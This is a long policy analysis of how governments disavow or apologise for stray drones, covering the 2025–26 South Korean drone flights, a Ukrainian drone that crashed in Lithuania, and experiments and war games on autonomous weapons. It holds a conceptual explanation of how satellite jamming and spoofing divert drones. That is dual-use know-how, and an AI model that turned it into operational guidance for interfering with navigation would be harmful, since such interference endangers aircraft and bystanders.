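Investigators found that the intelligence officer had dropped the idea and had no contact with Oh from December on, so they could not connect him with the January flight. They recommended no charge against a fourth official, also from the Defense Intelligence Command, because his dealings with the civilians had nothing to do with drones. The task force closed after 79 days, saying it had found no wider involvement by the command.

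### Whose act the flights were

The flights were probably private acts in law. None of the three civilians held a state post at the time, and investigators did not report that any official had instructed them or controlled the drones, which Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles would require for the flights to count as South Korea's acts. But if the intelligence officer approached Oh in the course of his duties, his encouragement was South Korea's act under Article 7, even if his superiors would have forbidden it. Encouraging a flight and judging its footage still involve the state less than launching it would.

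The intelligence employee's gifts to an old friend appear to be private acts. The employee's attempt to find out what the agency knew is harder to classify, because it may have depended on access that came with the job. Mexico was responsible for the murder of Jean-Baptiste Caire because the two officers who killed him used their rank and their barracks, but no court has had to decide whether something as small as an inquiry among colleagues would also make a state responsible.

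If the command had told Oh that it wanted more footage, any flight he made afterwards might have been under state instructions, and the question would have been easier to answer. The officer's decision to stop therefore mattered a great deal to South Korea's legal position. A similar problem could arise if a company tests an autonomous weapon near a border and shows the results to officers who might buy it. The officers' interest would not make the test a state act, but a request from them to try a particular route might.

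South Korea could also be responsible for failing to stop the flights if it did not take reasonable care. The crash at Yeoju is the best evidence that it did not, but the drone came down well inside the country during a test, and there is no sign that the police knew about the September flight.

### Lee's regret and Kim Yo Jong's answer

The unification minister, Chung Dong-young, expressed regret several times in February, and Kim Yo Jong responded favourably, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update April 7 2026* (2026). Lee waited until the inquiry was over to express regret. On 6 April he told his cabinet that an intelligence employee and a serving soldier had been involved, and that those responsible had carried out a "revolt" against their own country. "Although it was not our government's intention, we express our regret to the North," he said in a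 message to Pyongyang, quoted in a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *North Korea says South Korea’s Lee is ‘wise’ for expressing regret*.

Lee disavowed the drone flights and expressed regret in the same sentence, saying he regretted the military tension that reckless individuals had caused. He did not say that South Korea had violated the North's airspace, so he avoided conceding a breach of law.

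Kim Yo Jong replied the same day. She called his remarks "very fortunate and wise" and said her brother saw in them the attitude of a frank and broad-minded man. This was unusual language from the North, which had spent years describing the South as its most hostile enemy.

Her tone probably changed partly because of what Lee had admitted. In January she had threatened to retaliate if Seoul blamed civilians to avoid responsibility. By April he had said publicly that state employees had taken part, and all four flights took place under his own presidency, which began in June 2025. A government that wanted only to protect itself would have kept blaming civilians. The admission also explained facts that the North might have discovered anyway, such as the officer at the launch site.

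But Lee gave up less by his disavowal than Wakatsuki would have in 1931. He wanted better relations with Pyongyang, and two of the three civilians had worked for the predecessor he opposed. No popular movement defended the flights, and he had no territory to give back. Kim Yo Jong had her own reasons to accept, because a South Korean president had expressed regret to the North and she could describe this as good sense on his part. The exchange shows that a disavowal can satisfy a hostile government when the leader making it admits something damaging, but it is weaker evidence that the government believed all of it.

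Relations did not improve much, and Lee's candour about the drones did not earn his government's inquiries lasting trust from Pyongyang. The Institute for the Study of War judged in April that talks between the two Koreas were still unlikely. By the start of October, Kim Yo Jong was accusing Seoul of fabricating the results of another investigation, apparently into mine explosions at the border, and threatening retaliation, according to Dunya News' *South Korea's Lee urges North Korea to restore dialogue, pledges military buildup* (2026).

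### A conviction for unreported flying

Prosecutors charged the three civilians with violating the Aviation Safety Act and with "general aiding the enemy", a crime of harming South Korea's military interests. They asked for five years in prison for Oh and three for each of the others. On 16 September the Seoul Central District Court acquitted all three of aiding the enemy. It convicted them of flying drones weighing more than two kilograms without first reporting the flights, according to The Korea Times' *3 civilians get suspended prison terms for flying drones into N. Korea* (2026). The court sentenced Oh to eight months in prison and the others to six months each, with all three sentences suspended for two years.

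Prosecutors said that the North had recovered SD cards from the wreckage and learnt the drones' routes from them, which could have exposed gaps in the South's air defences. The judges studied the North's photographs and could see a receiver, a flight controller and a GPS unit, but no card. They reasoned that without a card, the North could not have reconstructed the flights from the controller alone. *북한 일대서 민간 무인기 촬영한 대학원생, 1심서 일반이적 혐의 무죄*, by 백, reports a dissenting view that the North had obtained the actual flight path and that this harmed the South's military interests.

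The court also doubted that Oh and Jang had meant any harm. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Former Yoon staffers not guilty of aiding enemy over Kaesong drone flights* (2026) quotes the written ruling, which found that Oh was closer to wanting to contribute to the country's defence. He had shown his footage to a soldier at the Defense Intelligence Command and asked whether it would be useful, and the command had looked into it. The judges still called the flights a dangerous act that could have given North Korea a pretext for provocation.

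That reasoning is sound as criminal law, but it doesn't fit well with Lee's disavowal. He had described a revolt against the state, while the court described men who hoped to sell drones to the state and had found an officer willing to consider them. A suspicious reader in Pyongyang could take the ruling as a sign that the South's military had been more interested in the drones than its president admitted. A government that relies on trials to prove its innocence has to accept that independent judges may reach findings that weaken its account. Prosecutors have appealed, according to OhmyNews' *[단독] 공소청, '북한에 무인기 날린' 대학원생 사건 항소*, so the acquittal is not final.

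The problem of the missing card could also arise with autonomous weapons. An enemy who recovered a log of why a weapon attacked could also learn from it how the weapon flies and what it looks for, so the owner has a military reason not to keep one on board. The weapon could instead send its log home during flight, but that requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam and may use to find the weapon.

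### An apology to Lithuania

Ukrainian drones began straying into Finland and the Baltic states in March 2026. Drones crashed in Finland, and further incidents followed in Estonia in May and in Latvia in August, where a drone was shot down. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Ucraina își cere scuze după ce o dronă s-a prăbușit* (2026) notes that Kyiv had meant such drones for targets in north-western Russia and that they had repeatedly come down in the Baltic states.

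On the morning of 18 October, the Lithuanian authorities told people in the north and centre of the country to take shelter because of an unidentified flying object. Two Italian Eurofighters under NATO command searched for it, but the pilots could not see it because of bad weather. It disappeared from radar and came down in the north. Fragments hit a moving car and bent its doors, but hurt nobody. Prime Minister Sinkevičius said there had clearly been some kind of explosion, according to 24 Chasa's *Украйна се извини за вероятно отклоняване на дронове към Литва*. Officials did not yet know whether the drone had carried a warhead.

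Ukraine's foreign ministry apologised the same day for the disruption, risk and concern. Its spokesman, Heorhii Tykhyi, wrote that the incident "may have resulted from Russian electronic warfare diverting drones" during an attack on military targets in Russia. He promised to share all relevant information with Lithuania and work with it to prevent a repeat, and called Russian aggression the root cause of the danger.

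Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, had already blamed the crash on Russia's war, which he said was spilling over onto NATO's eastern flank. Neither government treated the crash as a dispute between them.

The apology came before anyone had established the facts, so Lithuania did not have to wonder for two days, as Pakistan did, whether the owner would admit anything. But Tykhyi also named a possible culprit before investigators had examined the wreckage. His "may have" protects him if they find another cause, though headlines usually drop such qualifications.

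### How interference sends a drone off course

A drone can find its position from navigation satellites. Each satellite broadcasts its own position and the time, and the drone's receiver multiplies the signal's travel time by the speed of light to get its distance from that satellite. The receiver needs at least four satellites to work out its latitude, longitude, height and the error in its own clock. Timing must be precise because an error of a millionth of a second changes a measured distance by 300 metres.

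The signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a transmitter can jam them by drowning them out with radio noise. A jammed drone usually falls back on inertial sensors, which measure its acceleration and rotation to estimate how far it has travelled. Small errors build up quickly. A constant error *b* in measured acceleration makes the position wrong by roughly ½*bt*² after time *t*. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared, a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, puts the drone about 1.8 kilometres off after ten minutes and about four times as far off after twenty. A heading error of one degree also puts it more than ten kilometres off course over a 600-kilometre flight.

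Spoofing, the sending of false satellite signals, can divert a drone. A transmitter imitates the satellites' signals at slightly greater strength, and the receiver calculates a position that is wrong but looks normal. The autopilot, though working correctly, steers until that false position lies on the planned route, which shifts the drone's real track by the size of the error in the opposite direction. If false signals place a northbound drone 50 kilometres east of where it is, it turns west and settles on a line 50 kilometres west of its route.

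Russia's coast on the Gulf of Finland lies between Finland and Estonia, so a drone approaching a port there does not have to stray far to enter a NATO country.

A drone that has only a map coordinate can go astray in the same way as one that selects its own targets, but the software affects what happens next. If both are diverted into Lithuania, the drone with the fixed coordinate will probably hit a field, while one that searches for targets such as fuel tanks when its navigation system indicates that it has arrived may find and hit one.

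### What supports Kyiv's account

The drone was probably Ukrainian. Ukraine apologised for it and had no reason to accept blame for somebody else's weapon. Vilmantas Vitkauskas, who heads Lithuania's crisis management centre, said Ukrainian origin was probably the most plausible explanation. But Russian-made drones have entered Lithuania from Belarus before, so neither the apology nor his assessment replaces an examination of the wreckage.

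The evidence for Russian interference is weaker. Interference is technically plausible, and Russia has an obvious reason to jam drones that are attacking it. But Tykhyi offered no measurements, and a navigation fault or a wrongly entered route could also have brought the drone down in Lithuania.

Lithuania's defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, said the drone had come in from Poland, which lies well to the west of a direct line from Ukraine to north-western Russia. A spokesman for Poland's defence ministry said its radars had not confirmed this, according to Super Express' *Ukraińskie drony nad Litwą! Kijów przyznaje, że mogły zmienić kurs. Ukraina przeprasza*. Small drones flying low can escape radar, so Kaunas may be right. If he is, interference near the target would not explain the path. The drone must have gone off course much earlier, or someone must have planned a route around Belarus.

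If Ukraine planned the route, Lithuania could complain that Ukraine had used its airspace without permission, or Russia could allege that Lithuania had given permission. Helping Ukraine defend itself against an invasion may well be lawful, but Russia could use such an allegation to present a host state as a participant in the war. Kyiv's explanation that the drones were diverted unintentionally protects host states from that charge, because a country cannot have agreed to a diversion that nobody intended. Ukraine and Lithuania therefore both have a reason to prefer this explanation, so they would do well to publish evidence for it.

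Even if Russian signals diverted the drone, that does not show that anyone in Russia wanted it to reach Lithuania. Someone who jams a whole area to protect a port wants the drones to miss and may not care where they fall. Steering a drone to a chosen country is much harder, because the operator would have to know where it was, keep it within range of the false signals and adjust them as it flew. Russia might welcome friction between Ukraine and its supporters, but that is not evidence that it steered the drone into Lithuania.

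Several kinds of record could help distinguish these possibilities. A jammed receiver should have logged a loss of satellite signals, while a spoofed one should have logged a smooth series of positions that did not match the drone's inertial sensor readings. Nearby aircraft and ships would probably have experienced interference at the same time. To show intent, investigators would need further evidence, such as false signals that changed in step with the drone's movements, or repeated diversions to the same kind of place.

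The distinction affects Russia's responsibility more than Ukraine's. Ukrainian forces launched the drone, so the flight was Ukraine's act whatever happened to the signals. Russia may ordinarily defend itself by jamming weapons aimed at it, and a crash abroad would not automatically make the jamming unlawful. If Russia had deliberately guided an armed drone into Lithuania, it would resemble the saboteur in Deeks's scenario of poisoned training data.

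Ukraine might plead *force majeure* for a first diversion. By October that plea would have been weak, because it fails when a state has assumed the risk, and after months of stray drones Ukraine knew that its weapons could end up in friendly countries. Ukraine could still argue, though Lithuania has not forced it to, that it had taken reasonable care and that a country fighting for survival cannot stop attacking whenever there is a risk of interference.

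### Disavowing people and apologising for a machine

| When and where | Harm | What the drones' home government said | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Pyongyang | Leaflets over the capital; no armed clash | A vague denial, then a refusal to confirm or deny | Accusations from the North and a sharp rise in tension |
| September 2025 to January 2026, Kaesong area | Two drones crashed in the North; tension rose | Denied official involvement, then admitted it and expressed regret | Threats in January, approval in April |
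| 18 October 2026, Lithuania | Damage to a car; no injuries | Apologised the same day and suggested Russian interference | The president blamed Russia's war |

South Korea could show that its government had not wanted the flights by prosecuting the people responsible. The prosecutions took time, but each stage produced facts that North Korea could compare with its own. Investigators could ask who had paid for the drones and who had been at the launch site. Ukraine had no equivalent, because when a drone is diverted there are no accomplices to investigate, and it would be unjust to punish a crew that had launched it correctly.

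Ukraine could offer data instead, and Tykhyi promised to do so. The data could be better evidence than a confession, because Lithuania holds the wreckage and can check the data against it. The promise is also easier to keep because Ukraine would be giving details of a long-range weapon to a government that supports it. If the drone had fallen in Belarus, Ukraine would have had good reason to keep its records secret, and its apology would have come without data to support it.

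The two governments also differed in whom they blamed. Lee blamed South Koreans, including state employees, while Tykhyi blamed Russia. An apology is usually less persuasive when it also blames someone else, and the American statements about Iran Air Flight 655 were offensive partly because they held the victims' own government responsible. Ukraine avoided that effect because Lithuania also regards Russia as a threat. The same words would be less welcome in a country that was on good terms with Russia, or that suspected Kyiv of trying to draw it into the war.

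Blaming a third state also carries a risk that blaming one's own officers does not, because the country the weapon entered may feel obliged to respond to that state. Lithuania might have felt this obligation if it had accepted at once that Russia had deliberately sent an armed drone onto its territory. The owner of a stray weapon should therefore say whether it suspects interference in general or a deliberate diversion. Tykhyi's word "diverting" could mean either.

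A government whose autonomous weapon had attacked a neighbour could use both South Korea's and Ukraine's responses as models. It could name the commanders who set the target profile, as South Korea disclosed its officials' role, and hand over the weapon's records.

### When the same apology comes again

A state that apologizes for a stray weapon is saying that it meant no harm and that it will try to prevent another incident. Repeated incidents weaken the second assurance more than the first. Ukraine is Lithuania's ally and gains nothing from damaging cars there, so a fifth or tenth stray drone would not make hostile intent much more likely. Lithuanians can still believe that Kyiv is sorry, but each incident gives them less reason to believe that it will prevent the next one.

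Repeated incidents between rivals would damage both messages. A fourth drone over Kaesong looked to the North like a reconnaissance programme, and in a sense it was one, though a private company ran it. If India had fired a second missile into Pakistan a month after the first, few Pakistanis would have accepted another explanation that a crew had left connectors attached.

As long as Ukraine launches drones in large numbers, it cannot honestly promise that there will be no more incidents. Suppose, for illustration, that one flight in a thousand ends in a friendly country. The chance of at least one such incident in *n* flights is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for a thousand flights and more than 99 per cent for five thousand. If only one flight in ten thousand went astray, the chance for a thousand flights would be just under 10 per cent. The formula assumes that each drone goes astray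 independently, but one jammer can affect every drone in an area, so a month without incidents may be little help in predicting whether drones will stray in the next attack.

A believable assurance would therefore describe a change in the weapon or its use. The simplest change is to fly farther from the border, which leaves more room for error. Drones could also compare satellite positions with readings from their inertial sensors and ignore signals that imply an impossible jump, though a careful spoofer can shift the position slowly enough to avoid detection. Matching the ground to stored images, as the Zaporizhzhia drone did, does not depend on satellites, but it works poorly over cloud, snow or open water.

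A software boundary meant to stop a drone from attacking outside a permitted area can't protect against spoofing if it relies on the spoofed satellite receiver, because a drone over Lithuania may calculate that it is over Russia. The boundary needs an independent source of position. A safer design would keep the warhead unarmed until two sources placed the drone near its target. The drone might then fall in the wrong country without exploding, although the impact could still kill someone.

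These measures add weight and cost to weapons that Ukraine needs in quantity, and some would make its attacks easier to stop. For example, if a drone aborts whenever its sensors disagree, Russia can defeat it by interfering with those sensors. Ukraine's supporters may reasonably accept some risk to help it. But if one of these drones kills someone in Lithuania, people there will want to know what Kyiv changed after the October crash, not just that it regretted every earlier incident.

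The requirement should be stricter for autonomous weapons. Engineers may well respond to jamming by giving drones cameras and software that let them finish a mission without satellites or an operator. Fewer drones would then wander across borders, but those that did could be more dangerous, because a weapon that can recognise a fuel depot in Russia can also recognise one in Latvia. Before putting such a drone into service, its owner would need to give it a reliable way to determine which country it is in, and test that ability under jamming and false signals.

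## How people judge a machine's error: experiments and war games

The data that Ukraine promised Lithuania after the October crash would be more useful than an explanation alone, because a government that attacked on purpose can also blame the machine. The injured government must decide how far to believe the explanation, and whether even a genuine accident deserves retaliation. A little arithmetic helps with the first decision. Experiments and war games offer some evidence on the second, and several of them involve AI-enabled weapons, unlike most of the historical incidents. But their crises were invented, and the participants faced no real consequences.

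### What an explanation is worth

Suppose an injured government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an attack was deliberate. The owner then says that its weapon malfunctioned. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new figure:

*P* = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

Here *p* is the original probability that the attack was deliberate, *d* is the chance that a deliberate attacker would claim an accident, and *a* is the chance that the owner of a faulty weapon would do so. Suppose *p* is 50 per cent, deliberate attackers claim an accident 90 per cent of the time, and owners of faulty weapons always do. After the claim, the probability that the attack was deliberate is 0.45/0.95, or about 47 per cent. It falls by only about three percentage points because nearly every owner would make the claim, whether or not the attack was deliberate.

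Opening the weapon's logs is different if few guilty governments would dare to do it. The table assumes that 10 per cent of deliberate attackers and 80 per cent of owners of faulty weapons would open the logs. All these figures are illustrative, not estimates.

| What the owner does | Chance the attack was deliberate, starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Claims an accident | 47% | 78% |
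| Opens the logs | 11% | 33% |
| Keeps the logs closed | 82% | 95% |

The 80 per cent column might describe two governments already close to war. Open logs still help in that case, but they leave a one-in-three chance that the attack was deliberate, which a frightened cabinet may find too high.

Refusing to open the logs is also evidence of a deliberate attack, but it is weaker evidence if innocent owners often refuse too, to protect military secrets. If only 20 per cent of innocent owners opened their logs, a refusal would raise the probability that the attack was deliberate from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent. Forgery would make open logs weaker evidence of innocence. If deliberate attackers learnt to fake their logs and opened them 60 per cent of the time, open logs would lower the probability from 50 per cent to only 43 per cent. Logs are therefore most useful when the injured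 state, like Lithuania, has wreckage to check them against.

The calculation treats every attack as either deliberate or accidental, but an owner may also have been reckless. If a commander sends a poorly tested weapon close to a border and it attacks the neighbour, the neighbour may want to retaliate even though the commander did not order the attack.

### Whether an accident deserves retaliation

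Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, asked American national security experts to judge a hypothetical accident in which a rival killed American troops. The experts considered the accident more deserving of retaliation when it involved an AI-enabled weapon than when it involved only human operators. A government that blames the machine may therefore be worse off, even if it is believed, than one that blames a human operator.

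This is the most direct experimental evidence on how an injured state might react, and it suggests that a machine's error is no easier to forgive than a person's. But an AI-enabled weapon need not be autonomous, and someone who thinks an accident deserves retaliation would not necessarily advise a president to attack.

There are several possible reasons. *Algorithmic Aversion* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2024) cites psychological research in which people tolerate errors by humans much more readily than errors by machines. The experts may also have reasoned that the rival chose to field a weapon it could not fully control, or that other copies of the weapon would make the same mistake. The reason matters because grounding the fleet would address the fear of another accident but do less to satisfy someone who objects to leaving the decision to a machine at all.

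In a separate experiment, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg found that experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. Distrust of AI can thus encourage restraint as well as retaliation. But officials can be more cautious about AI analysis only if they know AI produced it.

### Where the blame goes

Blame for an individual follows a different pattern. For *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public. They varied how much autonomy the machine had and asked how far respondents blamed a drone's operator for a mistake that killed civilians. As the machine's autonomy increased, respondents blamed the operator less and had less personal trust in the operator, but their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed.

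This is consistent with the experts' harsher view of AI accidents, because people can excuse an operator and still hold the government responsible. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys 2018) cites research by James Igoe Walsh in which autonomy did not reduce the responsibility people assigned to civilian and military leaders. Together, these findings suggest that the public sees something like the accountability gap for operators but not for their superiors.

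If foreign audiences think the same way, punishing the crew after an autonomous weapon's error will do less to support a disavowal than it did for India in 2022. The public in the injured country might see the crew as scapegoats. Dismissing the official who approved the weapon, or publishing the test results that official relied on, would better match where people place the blame. No experiment described here tested either step.

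### When one's own machine misfires

The owner's officials must also make decisions after an accident. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a war game about this situation. Its 214 players had backgrounds in government, the armed forces, intelligence or academic research. They worked in 48 teams, each advising the American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where many small vessels of China's maritime militia were close to an American carrier group.

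The teams began by recommending a response and setting the rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether the briefing described the weapon as more or less accurate and its crew as well trained or poorly trained. In the next round, the president had used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and a misfire had killed Chinese militiamen. The teams then had to plan for a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo.

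China's posture had a detectable effect on the teams' choices, but neither the weapon's accuracy nor the crew's training did. An injured state's first response may therefore influence the owner's behaviour more than anything the owner already knows about its weapon.

The results on accuracy and training are weaker evidence than they look, because the game could easily have missed anything but a large effect. If each side of a comparison had about 24 teams, the share choosing a given option would have to differ by roughly 40 percentage points for the game to detect the difference four times out of five.

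Lamparth and colleagues also asked three OpenAI language models to simulate the teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. But the simulated discussions had what the researchers call a "farcical harmony", and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Newer models may do better, but it would be unwise to replace scarce human experts with simulated ones without first repeating this comparison.

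Christopher Whyte of Virginia Commonwealth University studied how officials behave when an AI system is in charge of operations. According to the VCU Wilder School, he ran two large simulated crises with military and policy professionals. Some participants had no AI, some had AI as a decision aid, and some faced a crisis in which AI had the authority to decide. Participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge, but behaved much as people do in an ordinary crisis when it was only a tactical aid.

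Hesitation would help if the alternative were a hasty attack, but not if the officials' own weapon had just struck a neighbour who was waiting for a call. Whyte argues that familiarity with the technology would not by itself end the hesitation, because officials are also unsure who is in command and who is morally responsible. A government could reduce the delay by deciding in advance who calls the other government first and what that person may say without further approval.

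### A malfunction as a way out

Leys makes the most developed argument that states could settle a machine's error more easily than a human one. He imagines a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shooting down a Turkish military jet with prominent politicians on board. Russia says that the autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check. Turkey demands American military action under the NATO treaty. The United States does not want to fight Russia, so it treats the shootdown as a possible accident and calls for international inspections or the withdrawal of the batteries.

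On this view, the truth of the claim matters less than its usefulness in letting both governments step back without appearing to tolerate an attack. As Leys puts it, "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb." He recognises that leaders may still blame the owner and retaliate to protect their credibility.

The experts who judged AI accidents more deserving of retaliation give that objection some support. But the victims in the experiment were the respondents' own compatriots, while in Leys's scenario the country looking for a way out is an ally of the victim and has lost nobody. A doubtful malfunction is probably most useful to a government that already wants to avoid a war, and least useful where the public is mourning fellow citizens.

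Leys also suggests that autonomy could reduce deaths. In another of his scenarios, an autonomous American aircraft rams a Chinese drone to protect a piloted fighter. Each government accuses the other, but no pilot has died. He contrasts two real incidents: the American outcry when Iran detained ten sailors in January 2016, and the muted response when China seized an uncrewed American submersible that December. But governments may send uncrewed patrols where they would not have risked a pilot, so confrontations could become more frequent even as each becomes less dangerous.

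The same uncertainty can also make a crisis worse. Leys describes a scenario in which an American drone identifies a Chinese air-defence radar as hostile and attacks it. Both machines and their logs are destroyed, each government accuses the other of starting the conflict, and fighting spreads. Each side assumes the worst, whereas a third country in the Turkish scenario can use the doubt to avoid fighting. In the earlier calculation's terms, both governments began with a high estimate of hostile intent and then lost the logs, the only evidence that could have lowered it.

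Later in that scenario, after a ceasefire, American submersibles with orders to sink Chinese warships have lost contact with their commanders, and one sinks a cruiser during the peace talks. American officials must admit that they can't recall the others until they restore their satellites, and China leaves the negotiations. The honest explanation makes matters worse because the danger is continuing. Even with complete records, a government can't give a believable assurance while it is unable to stop its weapons.

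Leys doubts that records could solve the problem even if they survived, because an audit trail explains an attack only after it has happened. He also argues that militaries cannot make autonomous weapons perfectly predictable, because a more adaptable enemy weapon would exploit that. This argument applies mainly to tactics. A ban on attacking civilian airliners or crossing a certain boundary would give an enemy little to exploit, so an owner could make those limits predictable without revealing how its weapon fights.

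### A war game with autonomous forces

Leys wrote his own scenarios, whereas players in a war game choose what happens next. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, which the American research organisation RAND published in 2020, includes a game set in a future East Asian conflict in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all have many AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research institution, has published an account of how the game went.

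After early manoeuvring, China's AI directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China then began submarine operations against Japanese shipping and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China then fired missiles at the allied fleets around the Senkaku Islands. The fleets withdrew after taking casualties, and China declared victory. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

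RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. But people also made important choices in this sequence. Japan and the United States decided that China's conduct had become unacceptable and attacked a crewed submarine. Machines also contributed by making the purpose of the blockade hard to understand and by providing targets whose destruction seemed to matter little.

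RAND also compared who made decisions with who was physically at risk. Escalation was less likely when people decided and machines were at risk, as was mostly true of the American and Japanese side. It was much more likely when machines decided and people were at risk, as was mostly true of China. Leys's hope that uncrewed clashes would be less dangerous may therefore depend on both sides having replaced their crews. If only one side has, an exchange that starts with the loss of its drones can end with the deaths of the other side's sailors. The more cautious American and Japanese arrangement also left the two countries reacting to Chinese moves.

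The account contains no example of a government disowning a weapon's act or apologizing for it, so the game provides little evidence about disavowal. It was also a single exploratory exercise, and other players might have stopped after the cargo ship sank.

Another tabletop game, run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, dealt with encounters between American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles. Breaking Defense reports that its expert participants favoured new safety rules for such vehicles even if China rejected or broke them. They judged that a drone that keeps its distance reduces the risk of an accident whatever vehicle it meets, but the game did not measure this reduction.

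### Giving up control on purpose

Players in the RAND game also changed the autonomy settings on their weapons to show resolve. The idea comes from Thomas Schelling's work on deterrence, which compares a crisis to the game of Chicken. Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Automating a threat might have a similar effect, because the machine will carry it out without anyone reconsidering.

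Leys describes a conventional version in which the United States could place autonomous weapons in South Korea and program them to strike the North if enough North Korean troops crossed the border. To convince South Korea that it would not call the weapons off, Washington would have to design them to cut their links with American commanders before attacking. A software fault or a large military exercise might then start a war that nobody wanted.

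In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested the nuclear version in Britain. Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, he would make the final decision, while in the other, AI would launch automatically when it detected a NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

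The researchers surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023 and about 1,060 in February 2024, showing each person one version. In October 2024 they surveyed 117 members of Parliament, who judged both versions in random order. Comparing each MP's two judgments makes better use of a small sample.

| | Effect of automating the threat in the first public survey | Effect among MPs |
|---|---|---|
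| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | More than 12 percentage points higher | No significant difference; about 39% in both versions |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% | About 9 percentage points lower |
| Perceived chance of a launch by mistake | More than 13 percentage points higher | No significant difference |

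For the second public survey, the researchers removed a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but the difference in willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant. In the first survey, automation had also not increased public support for higher military spending, so automating the threat had smaller political drawbacks than the researchers had expected.

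The result for MPs is puzzling because they became less willing to defy the threat even though they did not find it more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and wanted to avoid the worst outcome. MPs may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiment was not designed to separate these explanations. The researchers stress that automating nuclear weapons would be extremely dangerous and do not recommend it.

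In the experiment, intelligence agencies confirm the threat, which removes one of the main difficulties with such threats. Nobody can see a software setting from outside the way a driver can see a steering wheel fly out of a window. In the RAND game, Japan and the United States set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous during an exercise, and China only watched. A government that wants its threat believed would have to let the other side inspect the system, which would show its enemy how the system works.

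A leader who automates a threat also weakens any later excuse that the weapon fired by mistake. The British public might find that excuse easier to believe, since respondents in the first survey expected automated systems to make more mistakes. But the leader would have announced beforehand that nobody could stop the weapon. The injured state could accept that the launch was a mistake and still regard the decision to risk it as deliberate.

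### Support for the weapons is a separate matter

Several surveys measure whether people would support using autonomous weapons, but this is weak evidence of how they would respond to being attacked with one. Someone might want their own army to have an accurate autonomous drone and still demand retaliation when a neighbouring country's drone kills their compatriots.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran a survey experiment that asked 999 Americans to choose between an autonomous and a remote-controlled drone for a UN-approved operation against insurgents. Respondents were generally averse to the autonomous drone, but many switched to it when they read that it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Naming a military commander who would answer for civilian deaths had no detectable effect. Respondents chose before any mistake had happened, so this result does not show that accepting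 responsibility afterwards would be useless.

Some of the same researchers later ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues found that information about the risk of misidentifying targets affected people in all four countries in similar ways. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Overall support for using autonomous weapons was higher in China than in the other three countries.

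*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analysed a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, which Ipsos conducted in January 2026 in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents in every country rated fully autonomous lethal force lowest of six military uses of AI. People who saw AI in general as beneficial were more supportive of its military use, as were those with hawkish views on foreign policy. Unexpectedly, so were those who saw greater risks in AI, perhaps because they thought their country must not fall behind.

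RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War* (2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, deals more directly with the decision to fight. It found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for a proposed military intervention. But starting an intervention is different from responding to another state's accident.

These surveys are more useful for predicting pressure on the government that owns the weapon. If support depends on the error rate, a widely reported accident could turn that government's citizens against the weapon and make withdrawing it politically easier. If the public believed that the weapon made fewer mistakes than people do, the government would find withdrawal harder to justify, even if the neighbour demanded it.

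### Answers given without a war

The experts who judged the accident involving American troops were told that it was an accident. A leader whose country had been attacked would first have to decide whether to believe that, often from incomplete and contradictory reports. The experts' answers may therefore show how people judge a known error, but not how they behave when they are unsure whether an attack was an error.

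Survey respondents also don't bear the consequences of their answers. Someone who calls for retaliation in a questionnaire will not have to order it, lose an election over it or face the enemy's response. Plans made before a crisis are similarly unreliable predictors of what leaders will do. In 1962, Kennedy held back from a reprisal he had agreed to in advance. Fear of war could make leaders more restrained than survey respondents, while anger and public pressure could make them less so. War games add discussion and some time pressure, but their players don't have to live with the results of their decisions either.

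The samples are also narrow. The experiments on retaliation and blame used Americans, and the one on automated threats used British respondents, so their results don't show how Pakistani generals would judge an Indian weapon, or Chinese leaders an American one. Samotin (2026), a researcher at the United States Military Academy, notes that there is still little evidence on how armed forces interact with AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article on AI and nuclear risk, similarly calls the evidence "nascent" and argues that AI's dangers might make leaders more cautious instead of more likely to escalate.

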